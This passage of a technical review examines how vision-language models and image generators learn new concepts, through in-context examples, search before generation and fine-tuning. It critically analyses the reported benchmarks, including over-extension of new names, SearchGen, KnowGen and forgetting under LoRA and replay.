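The first finding is that models are slow to adopt a name that conflicts with what they have already learned. But calling a chair a chair instead of using the new name isn't really a mistake, so the test partly measures preference. The result is fairly encouraging for products that look like nothing else. The Xiaomi SU7 is a harder case because the names of the cars it resembles will compete with its own.

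More examples and a larger model may help. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what they learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. With 16 examples, accuracy on these pictures rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

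The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the labels on their examples made little difference, so they probably learned mostly the answer format. All three open models in the naming test are about this size and had only one example of each object. However, Wang and colleagues tested properties such as number and colour, which may be easier to correct than names.

### Names that spread too far

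The second finding comes from a test in which models and people received an object with its name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people rated 800 pairs in total, with three ratings per pair.

After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3 (somewhat disagree), while most models' ratings were still between 4 (neutral) and 6 (agree). By the last step, people rated invented objects about two points lower than familiar ones, but the models gave both similar ratings.

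The models ranked the alterations in much the same order as people did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini. An operator could therefore try accepting only the highest ratings. This may not help much with the open models, whose ratings mostly cluster near the top of the scale.

There is no correct answer to how much an invented object can change before its name no longer applies, so the gap is clearer evidence of a difference from people than of an error. Some alterations were faulty (18 of 100 in a manual check), but those should affect people's ratings too.

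In a smaller but less ambiguous test, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. In 30% of cases, the model gave a rating of 6, agreeing that both objects could have the same name. In most of these cases, the second picture showed an invented object. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

Suppose a car park counts SU7s using an assistant that has been given one example picture of the car. Ten SU7s and 100 similar sedans drive in. If the assistant recognises nine of the SU7s but also mistakes 20% of the other sedans for SU7s (invented numbers), it reports 29 SU7s, 20 of which are other cars. On a test with only pictures of SU7s, the same assistant would score 90%.

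### BISCUIT

In *Stop Mixing Things Up!*, Bao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train models to use names that appear only in an image. Each input shows a chart of labelled people, animals or symbols beside a scene, and the model answers a question about the scene. In one example they change a character's name from Caroline to Tom, so the model can't answer from memory. The model needs no further training to use a new name, but the chart must accompany the question.

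Their method, BISCUIT, has two steps:

1. An edge detector reduces the image to outlines. New attention layers process the outlines while the original image encoder stays frozen. The method then combines the two sets of embeddings, giving the outlines more weight when they differ more from the original. Training on 31,384 examples adjusts the new layers, the adapter and the language model.
2. The model trains on 38,954 examples with more detailed answers, each with a preferred and a rejected version. The rejected answer may be vague or give someone the wrong name. This step adjusts only the adapter and the language model.

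The main loss in the second step is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

where x is the image and question, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π is the probability the model gives an answer, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. A second term penalises long runs of words on which the two probabilities differ, which should concentrate the difference on decisive words such as names. As published, training also sets the weight of this term, so it could lower the loss simply by shrinking that weight.

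The accompanying test, BiscuitVQA, has 5,845 questions that Bao and colleagues kept out of training. The questions require short answers, descriptions, multiple-choice answers or step-by-step reasoning. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale up to 100, of how well the answers match the reference answers in meaning.

| Model | People | Cartoons | Animals | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
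| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with BISCUIT | 67.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with BISCUIT | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with BISCUIT | 63.9 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.0 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B with BISCUIT | 64.4 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77.8 | 66.4 | 61.5 | 71.9 |
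| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 86.6 |

BISCUIT improves every score. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats Gemini 2.5 on animals and nearly matches it on cartoons, but GPT-4o scores well above both throughout. GPT-4o may benefit from grading its own answers, while the trained models have the advantage of having seen this kind of composite image in training.

The improvement over earlier training methods is smaller, with BISCUIT 2 to 4 points ahead of the best of four alternatives when averaged over all the paper's categories. The outlines seem to matter less than the rest of the training in most cases. Without edge detection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still achieved about three quarters of the full improvement, though LLaVA-1.5-7B achieved less than half.

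Training lowers performance on other tasks. Across 11 other tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 85.3% of its earlier performance, and the other three models kept 94% to 95%. A loss of roughly 15% is large for a general assistant, though Bao and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. BISCUIT still retained more than the alternatives.

### How many examples, and which ones

The best number of examples depends on the task and the model. On Shabtay and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B without further training scored 57.5% with two examples, 66.6% with four and 84.6% with 16. Wang and colleagues found that large models kept improving from 16 to 32 examples. For bird species, Zhao and Yu got the best results with eight similar pictures and four counterexamples, and adding more examples eventually lowered accuracy.

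Little direct evidence exists on how many images an assistant needs to learn a single new object. Four to eight, taken from different angles and in different settings, seem a sensible start. An operator can then try sixteen and keep the larger set only if accuracy improves enough to justify the extra images.

Near-miss counterexamples are pictures of lookalikes labelled with their correct names. Zhao and Yu find them by running the model on labelled pictures and saving the ones it gets wrong. For each new question, the model makes a first guess, and the prompt then includes pictures that the model previously mistook for the same thing. If the guess is "Xiaomi SU7", these might be pictures of Porsche Taycans that it misidentified as SU7s. The extra steps add less than 5% to the time per question.

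In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 example pictures to help them identify a bird. Half of the examples were counterexamples, chosen to differ from that bird in one feature, such as the pattern on its belly. Compared with 32 similar pictures, this mix raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 65.4% to 72.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's only from 81.2% to 82.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more on questions that need general knowledge, where its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 47.8%.

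The gains for birds may be small because the similar pictures already include other species. A prompt with only SU7s has no such contrast, so adding a few labelled Taycans could help more there. This is a guess, because these experiments measured overall accuracy, not how often a model gives a new name to the wrong thing.

### Checking for over-extension before release

The check needs pictures of the new thing, its closest lookalikes, and unrelated objects, none of them used in the prompt. Each group needs its own error rate, because an assistant can score well on the new thing and still often mistake lookalikes for it. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026), a study of assistants that learn personal concepts, tests each concept on its own images and ten lookalikes found by CLIP similarity in a large public collection. An operator should also add known lookalikes by hand, since CLIP may miss some.

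Ten lookalikes are too few for a release decision. If an assistant correctly rejects all n lookalikes in a random sample, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 26% for 10 pictures, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

The test should use the same question that users will ask the finished product. An assistant that correctly answers "no" to "Is this an SU7?" may still write "SU7" when asked what the car is. In Tür and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between the naming and rating tests was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.29 for GPT-4o mini.

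## Generating pictures of things the generator has not seen

The mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo is Myaku-Myaku, a blue figure with a ring of red blobs and several eyeballs around its head. Nobody would guess that design from the words "mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo". *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading image generators asked for the mascot draw a polished but made-up character. The paper treats the mascot as newer than the generators' training data, but the organisers chose the design in March 2022, so for many current generators it is probably rare rather than new. The user gets a made-up character whether the mascot is rare or new.

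A generator gives no sign that it has not seen what a prompt describes, because its training pairs every caption with a picture and it never learns a case where the right output is no picture. A contrastive model at least produces a similarity score that an operator can compare with a threshold. A diffusion model doesn't calculate the probability of its finished picture, and that number would be hard to use anyway. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a zebra. Swapping its black and white stripes changes many pixels, but the picture still shows a zebra.

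### Missing knowledge or poor drawing

A wrong picture can mean that the generator never learned what the thing looks like, or that it can't draw what the request describes, such as a page of legible text. The simplest test is to attach a correct picture of the thing and repeat the request. If the result is now right, the generator hadn't learned the thing's appearance. If it is still wrong, the generator has trouble drawing the thing or using the reference. The request should put the thing in a different pose or setting from the reference, because otherwise the generator can pass by copying it.

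The two faults can occur together. *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen-Image, an open generator, sometimes got the details of several characters wrong even when a search had found the right information.

### Estimating uncertainty about a request

Franchi and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty about a request. A vague or misspelled request has several possible readings, and more training data wouldn't settle which one the user meant. More data would help with a request for an unfamiliar person or object, because that uncertainty comes from the generator's lack of knowledge.

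Their method, PUNC, asks a multimodal assistant to caption the finished picture and compares the caption with the request. One version of the comparison uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in the request}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in the caption}}$$

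Low recall suggests that the picture is missing something the user asked for, and low precision suggests that the generator added things. Suppose the request is "a red Xiaomi SU7 beside a lake" and the assistant captions the picture "a red Porsche beside a lake". The texts share five words in order, so recall is 5/7, or 0.71. But an assistant trained before the car came out might caption a correct picture "a red car beside a lake", which also gives 0.71. As published, the method also gives the assistant the original request, so it may repeat the car's name from there.

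Franchi and colleagues tested PUNC on four older generators, treating requests for unusual kinds of image as unfamiliar. This version of recall averaged an AUROC of 90.8% for microscope images and 89.0% for satellite images, but only 57.0% for textures. GPT-4 wrote the ordinary requests and a different model wrote the unfamiliar ones, so the two high scores may partly reflect differences in writing style.

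Generating two pictures from the same request and comparing them was a poor way to detect unfamiliar requests, with an average AUROC between 24% and 52%. A score below 50% means that the two pictures tended to be more alike for unfamiliar requests than for ordinary ones, so agreement between pictures is poor evidence that the generator has learned the concept.

Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, get a warning before the picture is finished. Their method needs a generator that combines several models, known as experts. It separates the experts at an early layer, gives each the same starting noise, and stops after one denoising step. The uncertainty is the average variance between their internal representations:

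$$U=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\text{Var}_{i}\,(m_{i,d})$$

where m_{i,d} is number d in the representation from expert i. The main test used four experts and 81,920 numbers.

This score separated Finnish requests from English ones with an AUROC of 73.9%. Among English requests, it was much less useful for predicting how well a picture would match its request. The CLIP score, which measures that match, was 31.58 for the quarter of requests with the lowest uncertainty and 31.22 for the quarter with the highest. Four experts trained before a car's launch could also agree on the same wrong car.

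*Pinocchio* (2026) applies a confidence estimator built for language models to finished pictures. On 3,750 pictures from five generators, the estimator's AUROC was 73.6% with no training on images and 95.3% after training on pictures from the other generators. Neither result covers things newer than the generator, so for a recent name, searching is safer than relying on the estimator for a warning.

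### How much outside knowledge matters

Wang and colleagues built SearchGen, a training set and test for image requests that need outside knowledge. They started from 20,840 requests to a commercial image service (their appendix gives 10,840) and sorted the failures into twelve categories: recent things, current facts, named people and characters, symbols, history, regional culture, app screens, charts, lettering, combinations of these, vague moods, and requests that leave something implied. Only the first two categories concern recent information, so SearchGen mostly measures gaps in a model's knowledge, whether the missing information is old or new.

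The requests mention 31,537 different things, of which 93.1% appear only once. Training on the popular ones would therefore leave most of these things uncovered.

The test has 651 requests that need outside knowledge and 100 that don't. Software filled in templates with things from the real requests, and a language model reworded the results. Gemini 3 Flash scores each picture from 0 to 100 on up to nine criteria. Four depend on knowledge, including a checklist of details and likeness to reference pictures. The other five concern drawing: image quality, lettering, naturalness, composition and physical plausibility. The overall score is the unweighted average of these scores.

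| Generator | 100 easy requests | 651 hard requests | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel (open) | 49.3 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| Flux.2-Klein-4B (open) | 51.0 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| Flux.2-Klein-9B (open) | 57.8 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 67.4 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 70.7 | 31.6 | 39.1 |
| Nano Banana | 63.1 | 44.1 | 19.0 |
| SeedDream-4.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 | 22.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.0 | 65.3 | 9.7 |
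| GPT-Image-2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the small performance drops of GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro to search built into the services. That may be right, but they concede in their appendix that the companies' public documentation doesn't specify whether these services search. A larger or newer training set could have a similar effect.

The size of the drops in score also depends on how the team chose the easy requests. They picked ones that generators already drew well. Some of those pictures came out well by luck, so their scores are probably higher than new pictures of the same requests would get. The appendix suggests that the team used Qwen-Image's results to split the requests. If so, this helps explain why the two Qwen models' scores drop the most, and why GPT-Image-2 scores no higher on the "easy" requests than on the others.

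The full table in the paper's appendix shows that Qwen-Image-2 draws worse on hard requests than on easy ones. Its image quality falls from 70.2 to 42.2, its physical plausibility from 75.6 to 48.2 and its lettering from 71.7 to 12.7. The five drawing scores account for almost half of its overall fall. These results contradict the paper's main text, which describes the drawing scores as holding steady, which would mean that the generators lacked only knowledge.

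The hard requests can be drawn, since GPT-Image-2's image quality rises from 69.0 to 75.1 on them. But they probably contain more text and diagrams, which weaker generators draw badly. The scoring model may also mark quality lower when the subject is wrong. Its scores agree well with people's overall (a rank correlation of 0.87 on 500 pictures), but less well on requests that need facts in text. Missing knowledge accounts for a large part of the 39-point fall, but this test can't measure its share.

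### When searching does harm

One remedy is to search for information before generating a picture. Wang and colleagues compared blind search, which looks up every possible gap in the generator's knowledge, with selective search, which uses Gemini 3 Flash to choose which gaps to look up. Selective search then keeps the better of two pictures, one made with the search results and one without. The table shows the scores for Qwen-Image-2.

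| Requests | No search | Blind search | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need no outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Need reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Need facts in text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Blind search lowers the score on easy requests by about ten points. Sometimes an unneeded reference replaces something the generator already drew correctly, and sometimes the generator copies the reference's background, lighting or layout along with the thing the user wanted.

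Selective search scores higher in every row, but keeping the better of two pictures would raise scores even if the choice of searches made no difference. The same model also appears to both pick the picture and score it. On requests that need facts in text, blind search alone provides 9.2 of the 11.2 points gained.

Some of the ten-point loss may not come from search either. If some requests were classed as easy only because of a lucky picture, drawing them again without search would also lower the score. Later results in the same paper support this doubt. A smaller trained searcher, also described as blind, raised scores on the easy requests from 51.0 to 54.6 for Flux.2-Klein-4B and from 49.3 to 52.6 for Bagel. To judge whether search does harm, an operator should therefore draw the easy requests twice without search and see how much the score changes by chance.

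### Gate, filter and integrate

To limit the harm, Wang and colleagues split the searcher's work into three steps:

1. **Gate.** The searcher lists what the generator may not know, rates each gap and looks up only those it rates critical or important, with at most three queries. A request for the Shanghai Tower triggers an image search, because generators often get its twisted shape wrong. A request for a porcelain teapot on a marble table doesn't.
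2. **Filter.** From the results for each query, the searcher picks the picture that fills the gap with the least extra content. For a display of the UV index in Atlanta, it picks a display for that city over a generic one and a clinic's safety page.
3. **Integrate.** The searcher rewrites the request to state what the generator should take from each picture. One rewritten request for a polar bear in the Sahara tells the generator to copy a dead acacia's forked branches and cracked bark from the first picture, and to invent the rest.

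The third step seems the most useful to copy, since anyone who attaches a reference picture can add such a sentence by hand. But the polar bear is a slightly odd example, because a modern generator can surely draw a dead tree without help.

### The knowledge boundary

How important a gap is depends on the generator, because one model may have learned the Shanghai Tower and another may not. Wang and colleagues call the dividing line the knowledge boundary. Let Q be the quality of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be a small tolerance. A piece of knowledge k is internal to the generator if searching for it adds less than ε on average, over all requests p that need it:

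$$\mathbb{E}_{p\mid k}\big[\,Q(p,\text{search for }k)-Q(p,\text{no search})\,\big]<\varepsilon$$

Everything else is contextual, meaning that the generator needs it from outside.

Suppose ε is 0.05 (all the numbers here are invented). Pictures of the Porsche Taycan score 0.78 without search and 0.79 with it, so the Taycan is internal. Pictures of the Xiaomi SU7 score 0.30 without search and 0.70 with it, so the SU7 is contextual. A factory's unreleased part, which has no pictures online, scores 0.10 without search and 0.11 with it, so the definition also classifies it as internal, even though the generator's training data included no pictures of it.

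The definition therefore measures whether search helps, which makes it suitable for deciding when to search. It doesn't measure what the generator can draw without search, because it puts things the generator already draws perfectly in the same category as things with no useful search results and things it can't draw even with a reference.

### Teaching the generator, then retuning the searcher

Wang and colleagues expect the boundary to move as a generator learns, so they train the generator first and the searcher second:

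1. Qwen3-VL-8B learns the three search steps by imitating worked examples.
2. This searcher prepares references and rewritten requests. The generator draws several pictures for each, and another model scores them. Preference training with LoRA then makes pictures like the best one more likely and pictures like the worst one less likely.
3. The searcher tries each request several times with the newly taught generator. It then trains further on the attempts that scored above the average for their request.

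The table gives results for two small open generators.

| System | Klein-4B, easy | Klein-4B, hard | Bagel, easy | Bagel, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, no search | 51.0 | 24.1 | 49.3 | 21.5 |
| Taught generator, no search | 49.9 | 25.0 | 48.8 | 22.4 |
| Original generator, first searcher | 54.6 | 26.4 | 52.6 | 23.4 |
| Taught generator, first searcher | 54.0 | 29.2 | 52.4 | 24.7 |
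| Taught generator, retuned searcher | 56.9 | 31.8 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| Taught generator, Gemini 3 Flash as searcher | 55.7 | 31.2 | 53.2 | 26.1 |

The full method adds 7.7 points to Klein-4B on hard requests, and the retuned searcher does slightly better than the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. All scores remain low. Klein-4B with search and both kinds of training reaches 31.8, about the same as Qwen-Image-2 without any of them.

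Wang and colleagues conclude that the generators absorbed knowledge they previously had to search for. The table gives little support for this, because teaching adds only 0.9 points when the generators work without search. Teaching also increases the gain from the first searcher, from 2.3 points to 4.2 for Klein-4B and from 1.9 to 2.3 for Bagel. By the paper's own definition, a larger gain from search means that less knowledge is internal. The generators seem mainly to have learned to use references better.

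The evidence for retuning the searcher is better. Retuning adds 2.6 points on hard requests with the taught Klein-4B but only 0.4 with the original, so a searcher can evidently adapt to one generator. On requests that need facts in text, however, both searchers lowered the taught Klein-4B's scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator had already learned those facts. A simpler explanation is that the generator is too poor at lettering to make much use of facts such as dates. It scored 4.2 out of 100 for lettering before this training.

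### Searching without changing the generator

*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that requires no training. GPT-4o directs OmniGen2, an open generator, in a loop. After OmniGen2 makes a first picture, GPT-4o scores each part of the request 1 if it is present, ½ if partly present and 0 if missing. It then gives the generator clearer wording, reference pictures from the web, or both. The loop normally runs twice and returns the picture with the highest combined score for meaning, coverage of the request and appearance.

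The test, NICE, has 100 requests about memes, news, popular culture, celebrities and niche topics, many of them from after 2024. A language model rated how accurately the pictures followed the requests. OmniGen2 scored 75.5 alone, 76.4 with rewording, 79.7 with reference pictures and 86.8 with both. Using both added 11.3 points, more than twice the 5.1 points from adding the separate gains, perhaps because a reference helps more when the request explains how to use it.

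Only part of this gain comes from new knowledge. The same system gained 5.5 and 6.2 points on two collections of ordinary requests. Subtracting gains of that size from the 11.3 points on NICE leaves about 5 points that can be attributed to new knowledge. The ratings are also suspiciously high. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator from 2022, scored 67.3 on the NICE requests. Either these requests contain a lot that is familiar, or the rating model could not recognize the new things.

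Gen-Searcher, by Feng and colleagues, also leaves the generator fixed but trains the searcher. The searcher, Qwen3-VL-8B, uses text search, image search and a page reader. It first learned from about 10,000 example searches, then was trained with a reward on 6,000 more requests. The reward averaged two scores, one for the finished picture and one for whether the rewritten request contained the right information. The second score was included because a weak generator can produce a poor picture even after a good search. Training with only one of the two scores lowered performance by about 2 points.

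Their test, KnowGen, has 630 requests that people checked by hand. Its score gives most weight to correct appearance and correct lettering:

$$K=0.1\,\text{faithfulness}+0.4\,\text{appearance}+0.4\,\text{lettering}+0.1\,\text{aesthetics}$$

Gen-Searcher raised Qwen-Image's score from 15.0 to 31.5, Seedream 4.5's from 31.0 to 47.3 and Nano Banana Pro's from 50.4 to 53.3. An untrained searcher with the same base model raised Qwen-Image's score to 22.9, so about half of Qwen-Image's gain did not require training the searcher.

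Feng and colleagues trained the searcher only with Qwen-Image, yet it helped Seedream just as much. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that each generator needs its own searcher. Retuning for one generator may still add a few points, but most of what a searcher learns seems to transfer to others, which matters to an operator who expects to change generators.

Part of Qwen-Image's gain may come from a change of model, because Feng and colleagues used its ordinary version without search and its editing version with reference pictures. Nano Banana Pro also generated the "correct" pictures in KnowGen, so they may contain its mistakes and bias the evaluation in its favour. Adding references slightly worsened the appearance of Nano Banana Pro's pictures, lowering their aesthetic scores by 4 to 6 points.

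### Things that are only a few days old

Most of these tests include many things with plenty of pictures online, as does FactIP, a set of 2,462 requests from *Unify-Agent* (2026) that ranges from celebrities to art toys and landmarks. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) built Savanna, a much stricter test of 500 requests, from news published in July 2026. For each thing in the news, they looked at eight image-search results from no later than three days after the article. They kept the thing only if at least half the results showed something else, such as last season's version of a football shirt.

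GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 out of 100 on Savanna, and Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1. The scale differs from SearchGen's, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose confusing cases. Even so, these scores are a strong reason not to conclude from GPT-Image-2's 0.1-point fall on SearchGen that it can draw any very recent concept.

Finding the right picture is a large part of the difficulty. The best existing search system, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found a correct reference picture for 51.5% of the requests. Li and colleagues trained a searcher, Ranger-8B, to work in a different order. It first reads about the thing to learn its distinguishing features, then checks candidate pictures against those facts and against each other, and then crops out everything except the thing. It found a correct reference picture for 67.2% of the requests.

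With Ranger's references, Nano Banana Pro's score rose from 26.1 to 58.9, so it could draw many of these things once it had the right picture. Ranger may have an advantage on this test because its training requests came from the same process as the test requests, applied to news from earlier in the year.

When *RS-Gen* (2026) finds no good picture, it tries other search tools, then a looser search, and then looks for a substitute with very similar visual features. To draw a new car such as the SU7, it could use a photograph of a Porsche Taycan. A substitute may be acceptable for a background detail, but if the object is the subject of the picture, a system should tell the user about the substitution or ask for a photograph.

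### Training on a few pictures

Before generators could use reference pictures well, people who wanted a new thing in a picture usually trained the generator on it. The two best-known methods, Textual Inversion (Gal et al., 2023) and DreamBooth (Ruiz et al., 2023), each need about three to five pictures of the new thing.

Textual Inversion applies name learning to image generators. It adjusts the new word's vector until the model can predict the noise added to the example pictures. The resulting file is tiny, but one vector can't hold much detail, so the generated pictures often resemble the examples only loosely.

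DreamBooth changes the generator's own weights. It ties the pictures to a rare word plus an ordinary category, such as "a [V] car", and minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_t,\text{"a [V] car"})\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon'-\hat\epsilon(x'_t,\text{"a car"})\|^2$$

Here x_t is a noisy example picture, x'_t is a noisy version of the original model's picture of an ordinary car, ε and ε' are the noise added to each, and the hats mark the model's predictions. The second term, with weight λ, helps keep the model from turning every car into the new one. The likeness is usually better than with Textual Inversion, but this method takes more computing and changes the model.

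Wang and colleagues group both with methods that train separately for each concept. Such training is impractical when almost every request names something different, and reference pictures have largely replaced it because they need no training. Training on a few pictures still makes sense for something a company draws every day, such as its mascot or an unreleased product, especially if references alone don't keep the details consistent. People now mostly use LoRA for this training, which keeps DreamBooth's approach but stores the change in a small separate file.

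## Updating the weights without losing old abilities

Search results and example pictures help only while they are in the prompt, whereas changing the weights stores a new concept in the model itself. But the model's existing abilities depend on the same weights, and training on new data often damages those abilities. Researchers call this damage forgetting.

The main options differ enormously in cost. From cheapest to most expensive, they are:

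1. Edit single facts. The operator changes a small part of the model, or attaches a small memory to it, so that one answer changes. *MINED* (2025), which tests assistants on facts that change over time, ran its editing experiments on a single H100 graphics processor.
2. Fine-tune on new items, either by adjusting every weight (full fine-tuning) or with LoRA. For LLaVA-1.5, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *KORE*, count 6,759 million trainable numbers for full fine-tuning and 340 million for LoRA.
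3. Continue training on a new year of data. This repeats the original kind of training but starts from the existing weights.
4. Retrain from scratch. Garg and colleagues give the example of one large contrastive model that took 240,000 GPU hours, or about a month on 400 processors.

For contrastive models, the name learning described earlier is another cheap option.

### Adding thousands of new facts to an assistant

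MMEVOKE, the test set that includes the Xiaomi SU7, measures the new knowledge an assistant gains from fine-tuning and the old abilities it loses. Jiang and colleagues collected 4,928 news items from CNN and 4,494 entities from Wikipedia, all from 2024 or later. To find new entities, they compared copies of Wikipedia from different dates and kept popular new entries.

Each of the 9,422 items has a training part and a test part. The training part is a picture, a general request to describe it, and a summary that averages 96 words. The test part is a question about a picture, usually a different one, with a short answer. In one test part, the picture is of a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the question is who shared the prize. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and questions, and four people who checked a sample of 100 items rated the questions 4.86 out of 5.

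The main score is strict. An answer counts as correct only if the reference answer appears in it word for word. If the reference is "31 May 2024", the reply "May 31, 2024" fails. A second score, F1, measures how many words the two answers share:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. The table gives both scores for LLaVA-1.5, in percent.

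| Method | Exact match | F1 | Exact match, news | Exact match, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.89 | 9.34 | 7.37 | 2.18 |
| LoRA | 15.23 | 18.31 | 17.72 | 12.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 18.02 | 15.17 | 21.35 | 14.37 |
| Retrieval by text | 24.05 | 34.32 | 37.32 | 9.50 |
| Retrieval by image | 25.25 | 37.11 | 19.28 | 31.80 |
| Retrieval by both | 40.68 | 57.51 | 40.12 | 41.30 |
| Given the needed text | 56.13 | 75.77 | 56.78 | 55.43 |

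Retrieval beat training by a wide margin, but the test made retrieval easy. The system searched the same summaries that the other models trained on, so the right one was always available. Retrieval performed worse as the collection grew.

Full fine-tuning scores higher than LoRA on exact match but lower on F1, probably because the fully trained model often recites a training summary instead of answering. A 95-word summary that contains the two-word answer gets full marks on exact match but an F1 of only 4%. Exact match therefore overstates what full fine-tuning achieved, though in most other cases it gives lower scores than F1. When the model had the needed text, its exact match score was almost 20 points below its F1, which suggests that many of the answers marked wrong were nearly right.

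Jiang and colleagues say that news is easier to learn than entities, because entities bring entirely new concepts while news mostly connects familiar ones. Scores after training were higher on news, but LoRA added 10.3 points to both groups, which doesn't fit this claim. The difference was already there before training.

The other model, Qwen-VL-Chat, learned even less. LoRA raised its exact match from 5.84% to 6.95% and full fine-tuning raised it to 10.16%, compared with 32.75% for the best retrieval. Jiang and colleagues chose these two models from 2023 so that nearly all the items would be new to them, but a current assistant might learn better. GPT-4.1, a newer model, used supplied text better, reaching 75.02% when it had the text it needed.

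The results for cars are worse still. The scores imply that the test has only 14 questions about car models. LLaVA-1.5 answered none of them correctly before training, none after LoRA and one after full fine-tuning. It answered three correctly with the best retrieval, and its F1 of 68.30% suggests that several more answers were close to correct.

After training, a model could also recall some facts in one answer format but not another. For example, it correctly wrote that the person in a picture had suffered a minor ear injury in an assassination attempt, but still chose the arm when asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question. The LiveVQA fine-tuning described earlier had a similar limit, because it tested recall only with multiple-choice questions.

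### What the training breaks

Jiang and colleagues measured forgetting by running LLaVA-1.5 on 12 older tests before and after training. With either kind of fine-tuning, the model lost about 26% of its earlier performance on average. The table shows four of these tests and two methods of limiting the loss.

| Measure | Untouched | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA with replay | Expert modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
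| Following instructions | 66.33 | 25.25 | 29.66 | 62.33 | 64.97 |
| Conversations of several turns | 26.37 | 13.03 | 13.70 | 19.31 | 18.66 |
| Saying whether an object is present | 86.87 | 74.22 | 73.97 | 85.44 | 83.93 |
| Science questions | 69.83 | 67.13 | 66.18 | 68.77 | 69.70 |
| Average loss on 12 tests | 0 | 25.9% | 25.7% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| New facts, exact match | 4.89 | 18.02 | 15.23 | 11.36 | 7.12 |

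Instruction following declined most, by 62% under full fine-tuning, and this also hurt results on other tests. When asked for a one-word answer on whether a picture contained a snowboard, a trained model explained what a snowboard is. Training on thousands of summaries had presumably taught it to respond to any picture with an encyclopedia-style entry.

Part of the measured forgetting is therefore a change in how the model answers. The model may still recognize whether the snowboard is there, but its answer gets no credit on the test. An operator should find it easier to restore the old way of answering than to restore a lost ability. Scores for science questions fell by only 4% to 5%, which also supports this explanation.

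### Replay, penalties and expert modules

Replay mixes old training examples with the new ones. Jiang and colleagues added a tenth as many old examples as new ones, or about 940, and the average loss of old abilities with LoRA dropped to 6.8%. Adding more old data did not steadily improve the result. A few hundred old examples seem to preserve much of the model's ability to answer questions, although performance on conversations of several turns still fell by 27%.

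Replay probably sacrifices less new knowledge than the drop in exact match suggests, because a model that still gives short answers has fewer chances to include the right words by accident. On the new facts, replay lowered exact match from 15.23% to 11.36%, but F1 hardly changed (18.31% to 17.98%). With full fine-tuning, replay lowered exact match from 18.02% to 11.07% but raised F1 from 15.17% to 18.03%.

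Expert modules keep new knowledge apart from old. MoELoRA, the version in this test, adds several small LoRA modules and a router that sets how much each contributes to an answer. Its average loss of 8.3% on old abilities was almost as low as replay's, but the model learned very little. Exact match rose by 2.2 points, compared with 10.3 for plain LoRA and 6.5 for LoRA with replay.

The 8.3% is also in doubt. The KORE paper, which has the same lead author and repeats many of these experiments, gives MoELoRA 35.03 for instruction following instead of 64.97. The two numbers add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be a reporting error. If 35.03 is right, the average loss is about 12%.

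A third approach penalises changes to the model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains on

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

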